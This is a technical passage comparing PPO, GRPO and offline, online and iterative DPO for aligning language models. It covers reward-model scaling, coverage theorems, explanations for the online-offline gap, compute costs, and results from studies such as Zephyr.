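PPO has parts that DPO lacks, and a developer can improve them separately. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. In best-of-16 sampling, responses selected with the larger model scored 10.3 points above the SFT model, while those selected with the smaller one scored 5.8 points above it.

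Little of that improvement carried over to the policy, whose overall average after PPO rose from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the increase came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where accuracy went from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on about four times as much data, from a mixture of sources, raised its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the overall average of the policy trained against it fell to 61.6.

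Developers can also change the prompts used in PPO, because PPO needs no labelled responses for them. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the policy reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% after SFT. Offline DPO can't use such prompts until someone has collected and compared responses to them, which gives PPO an advantage when a developer has one target skill. For general use, however, adding maths and coding prompts to the mix slightly lowered the average score.

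The best PPO model scored 1.8 points higher than the best DPO model. When the researchers repeated the recipe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, PPO scored 65.8 and DPO 64.1, a gap of 1.7 points. But with the mixed prompts, the Llama 3 policy scored 58.9, down from 61.3 before any preference training.

These gains took much more computing time. PPO on UltraFeedback ran for about three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, after roughly ten hours of reward model training, while DPO took nine hours on a cluster of 128 or 256 chips. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. A faster version, which generated responses in batches of 512 instead of 64, cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours but lowered the average score by 0.6 points, nearly all of PPO's average lead over DPO.

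### Programming contests and PPO's settings

Xu and colleagues found the largest gaps in code generation, where they used test cases to check whether a program was correct. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO on the APPS problem set, they sampled five programs per problem from the model, sorted them using the same tests, and trained on the resulting pairs. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. They count this as iterative DPO because the training pairs use the model's own output.

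The table shows how often at least one of five attempts solved an introductory problem.

| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

DPO made the model worse at every size. PPO didn't help the smallest model either, but its gains grew with scale.

PPO's 22.4% result comes from CodeContests, a harder set. For each problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, tries them on the public tests, and submits ten to be scored on hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2%, and the previous best, DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode, had solved 16.4%. Offline DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass over the data, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%.

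A score of zero suggests that this DPO run was broken rather than that DPO had reached its limit. The researchers tried several batch sizes but used a single learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for all their DPO experiments, and they didn't report trying a lower one after the collapse. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. These tests also had near-perfect rewards, whereas RLHF has to learn its reward from human judgements, so the results show more about how PPO performs with a reliable score than about how it performs with preferences.

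PPO needed careful settings to get these results. Xu and colleagues added three techniques one after another, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for dialogue and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama for APPS:

| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
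| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving-average reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard average and spread, so an unusual batch can't cause an oversized update. Larger batches, of 512 rollouts by default, make each update less noisy. A moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy instead of staying frozen, so the KL penalty discourages sudden changes without holding the policy close to the SFT model for the whole run.

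On dialogue, even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611, and the three techniques together added only 0.012. On code, PPO helped only with these techniques. Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, so a team that tried only basic PPO would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes a coding model much worse.

Settings that work in one system don't always work in another. Ivison and colleagues got their best results with batches of 64. When they first tried 512, training became unstable because the critic couldn't keep up, and they had to change how often the system recomputed its predictions.

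### Responses outside the data

Xu and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for DPO's failures, which builds on the problem of missing responses. They prove that any policy that PPO can reach by fully optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimise the DPO loss and are out of PPO's reach. Their example has three possible responses and one comparison, in which the first response beats the second:

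| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy with minimal DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The DPO loss doesn't depend on the probability of the third response, so training can move nearly all the probability to that response. PPO can't do this, because its KL penalty would be infinite for a response that the reference model never produces.

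A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is finite and PPO's protection is weaker than in the example. The theorem also describes solutions DPO could reach, though training may not lead to them. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low.

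If the explanation is right, a starting model unlike the data should lower DPO's performance more than PPO's. Xu and colleagues tested this on APPS by replacing the 13-billion-parameter SFT model with the plain pretrained one. DPO's average success rate fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a much narrower task. Their models turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of coordinates that adjusts a loudspeaker's sound. They built a map of listeners' preferences from about 90,000 interactions and used it to calculate rewards for GRPO and to create preference pairs for offline DPO. The table shows how often two small Qwen2.5 models gave a valid pair of coordinates for an unfamiliar type of request.

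| β | GRPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 98% | 100% | 10% |

GRPO samples its own malformed answers and gets the lowest reward for them, so it learns to stop producing them. Offline DPO does not get this correction. Lanchantin and colleagues also point out that no theorem establishes how much a fall in the DPO loss should raise the expected reward. Stylianou and colleagues also report 0% for DPO at $\beta=0$, but that result is uninformative because DPO's gradient is proportional to $\beta$ and is therefore zero there.

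DPO had problems besides format. With DPO at $\beta=1$, the smaller model gave valid answers 98% of the time, but its settings scored 0.30, compared with 0.50 for GRPO, on a scale where listeners' favourite is 1. The researchers deliberately left out constrained decoding, a common technique that blocks malformed output, so the test exaggerates how often the format would fail in a finished product.

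Their best model used both methods. They trained it with GRPO, had it generate new candidates for preference pairs, added the known best settings where it had missed them, and then ran DPO. This raised the larger model's score from 0.52 to 0.60. But the extra stage was unreliable. It improved results for four of the ten combinations of model size and number of rollouts they tried, and harmed the other six.

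### Comparisons with GRPO since 2024

Most newer studies compare DPO with GRPO instead of PPO, and many use verifiable rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about RLHF. One of the more careful, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), puts 51 algorithms into one framework with shared data handling and evaluation. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems.

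With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO reached 49.1%. The 8.9-point gap is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.6 points for each method. But SFT on the dataset's own solutions reached 54.4%, so much of DPO's deficit is unrelated to reinforcement learning. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO beat GRPO by 1.5 points.

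The lead also disappeared on other tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best of five methods scored only 0.54 points higher than the worst, and GRPO came fourth. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the gap between best and worst was 0.47 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, and suspects that part of the GSM8K gap comes from learning to present answers in the expected format.

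Two other versions of GRPO did much worse than DPO on GSM8K, at 39.6% and 5.2%. Choosing either would have lost a developer more accuracy than the better version gained. None of the 19 alternatives to the standard DPO loss brought a statistically significant improvement. SimPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends to most practitioners, was 11.5 points worse.

Other results from 2026 point in several directions:

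- In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the model being trained chooses how to set up AI agents. On GSM8K, PPO reached 85.7%, GRPO 81.2% and DPO 79.8%. GRPO finished closer to DPO than to PPO, so its results aren't a safe substitute for PPO's.
- *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) compares methods for choosing genomics tools. DPO collapsed at all three values of $\beta$, while GRPO scored between 43.9% and 45.6% in four additional configurations. Both were baselines for a new method, which scored 52.6%.
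- *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports a near tie. GRPO beat a mixture of ordinary training and DPO by 0.0021, and the researchers say the comparison doesn't isolate the loss.
- For *StatLLaMA* (2026), a language model for statistics, the developers tried GRPO first. It was so sensitive to its settings and data mix that it often improved one test at the expense of another. They switched to DPO, which produced their most balanced model.

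The StatLLaMA result favours DPO on practical grounds, because a method that can produce better results is of little use to a group that can't find the settings needed to get them.

All these studies compare the methods with one another. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared them with the best result that any method could achieve. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from the DPO derivation, they prove that the average gain in reward on a prompt is exactly

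$$\beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

They also show how to estimate this gain before any training, using only the starting model's responses. The estimate gives the highest reward possible for each amount of KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short. Best-of-n has to generate many responses every time someone uses the model, so using it instead would take much more compute. But its success shows that PPO and DPO both leave room for improvement with the same reward.

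### Tuning, judges and model size

Ivison and colleagues made a reasonable effort to tune both methods. They tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four penalty strengths and several batch arrangements for PPO. DPO worked best with $\beta=0.01$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Xu and colleagues used ten times that $\beta$ and twice that learning rate. They found that varying $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference, but never tried a value as low as 0.01.

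DPO is easy to run but can be hard to tune. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, ran three offline methods with many combinations of settings, using about 86,000 GPU hours. The best runs of DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO were almost equal. At the 75th percentile of runs, DPO fell further behind, and many of its runs never improved on the SFT model. A group that can do only a few runs should therefore expect lower scores from DPO than the published ones.

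Some of the differences are also close in size to the noise. Ivison and colleagues give two overall averages for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a test of training speed. That half-point difference is almost half of PPO's lead over DPO on that dataset.

The choice of judge can change which model looks best. When Ivison and colleagues extended PPO to three passes over the prompts, scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses, kept rising. But accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one pass, and performance on IFEval, which automatically checks whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after half a pass. Weakening the KL penalty also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered GSM8K accuracy. The reward model had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so PPO was optimising for the preferences of the same model that judged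 AlpacaEval 2. Across the five datasets, PPO led DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.1 in the instruction-following category as a whole.

Model size is harder to account for. The largest models in the two 2024 studies had 13 billion parameters for general tasks and 34 billion for code. PPO's growing gains on code suggest that its lead might widen in larger models. Extrapolating such a trend is risky, because in Li's experiments SimPO was the worst offline method at 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Li ran no online reinforcement learning at either size.

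No developer has published a controlled comparison of PPO and DPO on a frontier model. In 2024, Lambert relayed an off-the-record claim that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5%. That may be true for frontier models, but the public evidence can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

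## Does the gap come from reinforcement learning or from training on fresh samples?

Most of the gap seems to come from training on fresh samples. DPO does about as well as GRPO once it trains on the policy's recent responses, with no change to its loss. Researchers still disagree about why fresh samples help. They have to be scored, usually by a reward model, which may account for part of the gain.

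Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO can't settle this, because they differ in both their loss and the source of their training responses. PPO is hard to run on old responses, so experimenters usually keep a DPO-style loss and switch between old and fresh responses.

Online DPO works as a loop:

1. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores them.
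3. A high-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and a low-scoring response the rejected one.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy, and the loop starts again with the new weights.

Semi-online DPO runs the same loop, but the weights that generate the responses can be several updates old. Iterative DPO refreshes those weights even less often. It generates responses to a large set of prompts and trains on all of them before starting another round with the new model.

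### Changing how often the generator gets new weights

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. For conversation, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene. Their offline run also used the model's own responses, ranked by Athene, but all of them came from the starting model. For mathematics, they trained separate models with an automatic answer checker as the reward.

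The AlpacaEval columns show win rates from two judges, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard also tests conversation, and Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | – | – | – | 58.9 |
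| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

With the GPT-4 judge, online DPO scored 29.9 points higher than offline DPO and 7.9 points higher than GRPO. GRPO led on Arena-Hard with the GPT-4o judge, and on Math500 all the online and semi-online runs finished within 1.7 points of one another, with standard errors of about 1.2. Whether DPO or GRPO does better therefore depends on the test, but offline DPO came last among the trained models on all of them. Averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect answer made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to that averaged loss.

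The conversation runs give the cleaner comparison because all the DPO runs there kept the same frozen reference model. In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO refreshed the reference model along with the generator, but offline DPO didn't. This difference could explain some of the five-point gap on Math500. Without the refresh, online runs were at risk of collapsing into very short answers.

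Online DPO on WildChat alone improved conversation but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 before training to 35.0. Training on WildChat and math prompts together raised the Math500 score to 57.3 and the GPT-4o AlpacaEval win rate slightly, to 65.6. Fresh samples make the policy better at whatever the reward measures, so a developer who trains online needs a reward for each skill that matters.

### Five explanations for the gap

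Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier run a similar comparison with the IPO loss in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used T5 models and four public datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel every dataset and evaluate the final policies.

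The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label the policy's fresh responses. Both kinds of run therefore learned from the same simulated human judgements.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but used one fixed set of values for the online runs, which gave the offline runs an advantage.

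They then tested five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Train offline on all the responses from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from a policy that has finished online training | Only slightly better than SFT |
| A policy judges responses less accurately than a preference model | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its own responses | Almost no correlation |
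| The loss is at fault because it pushes rejected responses down | Use ordinary SFT on the preferred response of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

In the most informative test, an offline policy was trained on the online run's data in shuffled order. Replaying the data in its original order would have reproduced the online run, because the starting weights, loss and data would all be the same. Shuffling changes only when the policy sees each response. A response from near the end of the online run might arrive at the start, when the policy would almost never produce it. The offline policy performed much worse than the online one, even though both saw the same responses and labels.

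Performance stayed level when Tang and colleagues shuffled a little, then dropped sharply as they shuffled more. The first result fits the later finding that semi-online DPO works.

In the second test, excellent responses were poor training data when they came from a policy very different from the one being trained. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, probably because they resemble the start of an online run. A developer who can't train online can still generate the pairs with the model they are about to train.

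The third test separates a policy's ability to pick the better of two responses from its ability to write good ones. Offline training taught the policy to pick the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs. The online policies stayed at or just below 50%, no better than guessing, yet wrote better responses. Online training doesn't use a fixed set of pairs, because the responses being compared change as the policy improves.

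Variety of data could still explain part of the gap. With SFT on preferred responses, training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. With the IPO loss, the gap between shuffled and online data shrank as the policy grew, on two of the three tasks tested. Timing may therefore matter less for large models than these small ones suggest. But the shuffled dataset comes from an online run, so using it doesn't avoid the work of online training.

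### The coverage argument

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of fresh samples depends on whether the dataset already contains responses like the ones the reward model scores highest. If it does, online training gains little. If it doesn't, the policy has to move away from the data to find them, and online methods do this better. The paper also found that fresh samples and a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses help in separate ways, so using both works best.

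A reference model covers a response well if it gives that response a reasonable probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves, roughly, that DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the reference model covers every response that any policy might give. RLHF needs good coverage only for policies that stay fairly close to the reference model.

To state this more exactly, let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. The coverage constant $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all policies and responses. $C_{\mathrm{near}}$ is the largest value over policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. Then, up to constant factors,

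$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

RLHF gets the smaller constant because its penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can gain more than $2R$ in reward over the reference model. The reference model has no penalty, so a policy can only beat it on reward minus penalty if its own penalty is at most $2R$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so the KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$.

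DPO has no such limit. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the reference model gives responses A and B 50% each and never gives C, and A and B both have a true reward of 0. If a policy's implicit reward is −0.1 for both A and B, it is close to the true reward for each. But the log-ratio is then −1, so A and B get only about 18% each, and the other 64% goes to C. This shift doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B. Xu and colleagues' three-response example made a similar point, but it relied on people always preferring one response. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains when preferences are noisy and the learned rewards are almost correct.

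For a real language model, $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is finite but enormous. With $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. A policy that always gave that response would make the ratio at least $10^{470}$, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The researchers acknowledge that $C_{\mathrm{near}}$ can be very large too. The theorem shows that DPO can drift in a way RLHF can't, but not how far a typical DPO run will drift.

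Their experiments give a better idea of the size. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's fresh responses. Nothing has to score these responses, so HyPO needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, it gave these results:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
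| Pythia, 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Controlling drift therefore helps, but HyPO's win rates were still below the PPO win rates other researchers had published for the same task. Missing coverage looks like one of several causes of the gap.

### Does the reward model explain the gain?

All the online experiments except HyPO also score the fresh responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a separate reward model is a large part of why online training works. The paper sets out to explain how the reward model can help when it learns from the same human comparisons as DPO, and so can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. Generating new responses adds no human judgements either.

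They prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds however small or narrow the dataset is. With a reference model in the objective, the policy must also be able to represent that optimum. The result is consistent with the coverage theorem because Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores are bounded. DPO's implicit rewards are not bounded, so in their setting the two can't express the same rewards.

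In practice, online training still outperformed offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both approaches used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same SFT model. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses per prompt and used the ones that a reward model of the same size scored highest and lowest. A second pass of offline DPO over the human data didn't close the gap, but a round of online DPO improved the offline DPO policy without any new human data.

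"Online" has a weaker meaning here than in Lanchantin and colleagues' work. Each round used responses from the policy as it stood at the start of that round, so it was closer to one round of iterative DPO.

The researchers then looked for explanations other than the reward model:

- **Better control of drift.** Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained.
- **Easier optimisation.** If extra samples simply made the problem easier to solve, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
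- **Wider data for the reward model.** They built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's own responses, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.

They favour the explanation that judging an output is easier than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it avoids the walls and reaches the exit, whereas finding one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. If good summaries follow fairly simple rules, a reward model can learn those rules from few comparisons, and online training then searches only among policies that score well under them. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the data for complicated reasons. This resembles Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy has more to learn than a reward model because it must choose every token.

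Two results support this. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same model and used the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also almost as good at picking the best of several responses, as expected if judging summaries is easy.

One of their results also fits the simpler view that fresh samples matter. On the narrow dataset, online DPO starting from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Both had trained on the SFT model's responses, so the online version's samples were no fresher, and its reward model alone made no visible difference. Performance improved in the next round, which used responses from a newer policy.

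### Putting the reward model's knowledge into offline DPO

A method that uses a separate preference model without fresh responses can test how much that model contributes. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose one called DP3O. It first trains a preference model on the offline pairs, and then uses that model's probabilities as softer labels for the same pairs. Ordinary DPO treats each recorded choice as certain. DP3O's target probability for the chosen response is

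$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference model's estimate and $\alpha$ sets how far to trust the original label. With $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=0$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the best margin for the pair is about 0.85, whereas DPO would keep pushing it towards infinity.

The researchers compared the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a single-turn subset of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. A Mistral model supplied the "true" preferences and judged the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. Each win rate is an average of the win rates against the SFT model and against the dataset's chosen responses. The last two columns show results with some of the training labels flipped.

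| Method | Training time | Win rate | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 hours | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 hours | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO was still 4.7 points ahead of DP3O, although the paper's abstract describes the two as comparable. DP3O did worse when its softer labels came from a DPO policy's implicit reward, so its performance depends on the kind of model that supplies them.

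Zhang and colleagues also found a possible reason why a separate model learns preferences better. When they assigned labels at random, the policy could memorise them all through its implicit reward, while the preference model did no better than chance. Both used the same underlying network, but the preference model's output layer reduces each response to one number. If the preference model can't memorise noise, it is more likely to learn any real pattern in the labels.

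Training on fresh samples made results worse when the labels were bad. With 45% of labels flipped, the preference model was nearly useless, and iterative DPO trained on its mistakes each round. The average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. Ordinary DPO stayed much higher because it never selected responses that the faulty model scored highly. A group with unreliable labels should check its reward model before building an online loop.

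The methods so far fall into four groups:

| | No separate preference model | Separate preference model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed responses** | Ordinary DPO | DP3O |
| **Fresh responses** | HyPO | Online and iterative DPO, PPO, GRPO |

HyPO and DP3O each add one ingredient, and each beats ordinary DPO without matching the methods that have both. The experiments used different models and tests, so we can't tell from their scores which ingredient matters more. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that fresh samples can matter a great deal. Their offline DPO run used a strong reward model to rank the policy's own responses, yet it scored almost 30 points lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval. Both runs used the reward model, so having one can't explain the difference, although the online run applied it to responses that kept improving.

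### A research agent trained offline

Fresh samples are most expensive when each one uses outside services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web. In a trial of GRPO, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that two other groups' full online runs cost more than $2,900 and $4,300 in search fees.

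They used two offline stages instead. The model first learned from 33,000 successful research attempts by stronger models. It then made several attempts at each task, and another language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst produced up to four preference pairs per task, about 21,000 in total. These pairs came from the model being trained, an approach that Tang and colleagues' results would support.

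DPO improved on SFT in all six tests, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The table compares the result with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size that another group trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Test | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, with DPO | WebExplorer, with online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
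| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent wins three tests. This is good evidence that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but weak evidence about which method is better, because the two groups used different training data. The benefit of online training can vary widely, as published results for other agents show. On the Chinese BrowseComp test, reinforcement learning raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-V2 from 28.3 to 44.1 but lowered that of the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive from 15.7 to 15.1.

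Zhou and colleagues put their search cost at zero, but this excludes the web searches used to collect their training data. Their sample tasks needed about 11 tool calls each, so the 33,000 successful attempts alone would involve roughly 370,000 calls. At their price of $1 per thousand searches, that could cost up to $370, about the same as the GRPO trial. The saving comes from running the searches only once. Because the group released its data, others can train on it and repeat failed runs without paying for more searches.

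### What online DPO puts back into the system

Online DPO loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive, because it needs an inference engine to generate responses, a way to send new weights to that engine, and a reward model or checker to score the responses. It still avoids PPO's critic, advantage estimates and clipping. Its models take up as much memory as GRPO's, since both methods keep the policy, reference model and reward model. Online DPO saves some memory during the update because it trains on only two responses per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group.

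To train an 8-billion-parameter model, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs for training and 8 for inference, or 16 when they combined conversation and mathematics. That is a lot of hardware for a model of this size, and far more than hobbyists use for offline DPO. The trainer ran as one program, while the generator, reference model and reward model ran as separate services that developers could swap. New weights went directly from the training GPUs to the inference GPUs. The system closely resembles the PPO pipeline but has one fewer model.

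Semi-online DPO needs the same parts but synchronises them less often. With a refresh every ten updates, the system transfers weights a tenth as often and can generate the responses for all ten updates in parallel. One slow response no longer holds up every step. DPO also has no equivalent of PPO's correction for stale responses, which a team could implement incorrectly. The researchers didn't measure how much time this saved, which would depend on how well a team's software overlaps the work.

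The limit on how stale the responses can be varies by task. Refreshing them every 100 updates gave the highest Math500 score, but was too unstable for conversation with the settings used. The conversation dataset was small enough that 100 updates meant about three passes through it. Even at shorter intervals, DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common, but someone still has to watch the runs and find settings that work.

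Iterative DPO is the easiest version for a small group to build, because generation, scoring and training can be three separate jobs. Each job reads files that the previous one saved, so no job has to update a running server, and a crash affects only one job. The same GPUs can do all three in turn. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three rounds took about 2.9 times as long as a single offline DPO run.

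## What goes wrong when DPO is run on whatever preference data are available?

DPO trains a model to reproduce whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether or not the difference is related to quality. On unsuitable data, it can make good responses less likely and teach the model to ramble or to introduce itself by another model's name. Online training corrects some of these faults, but with offline DPO the developer has to find them in the data or in the finished model.

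### What Zephyr got right

In October 2023, five months after the DPO paper, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues published *Zephyr*, which described one of DPO's first successes. They started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models and GPT-4's ratings of all four. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always taking the worst would have made the pairs less varied and the better response easier to identify.

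Their peak learning rate for DPO was $5\times10^{-7}$, 40 times lower than their rate for SFT. The default in the DPO paper, $10^{-6}$, was only twice as high, so the right range had already been published. An ordinary fine-tuning rate would have been far above it. Runs took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, short enough to try several settings.

The group also tested which stages mattered. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

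| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Training the model to imitate UltraFeedback's best responses made it worse, while training it to contrast them with weaker ones made it better, at least on MT-Bench. The 0.4-point gain on AlpacaEval is smaller than the margin of error. Without SFT, the model did not properly learn the format of a conversation.

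The released Zephyr model had three passes of DPO and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times its size and was trained by Meta with RLHF, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the test scores, which probably inflated Zephyr's score, and Zephyr remained weak in maths and coding.

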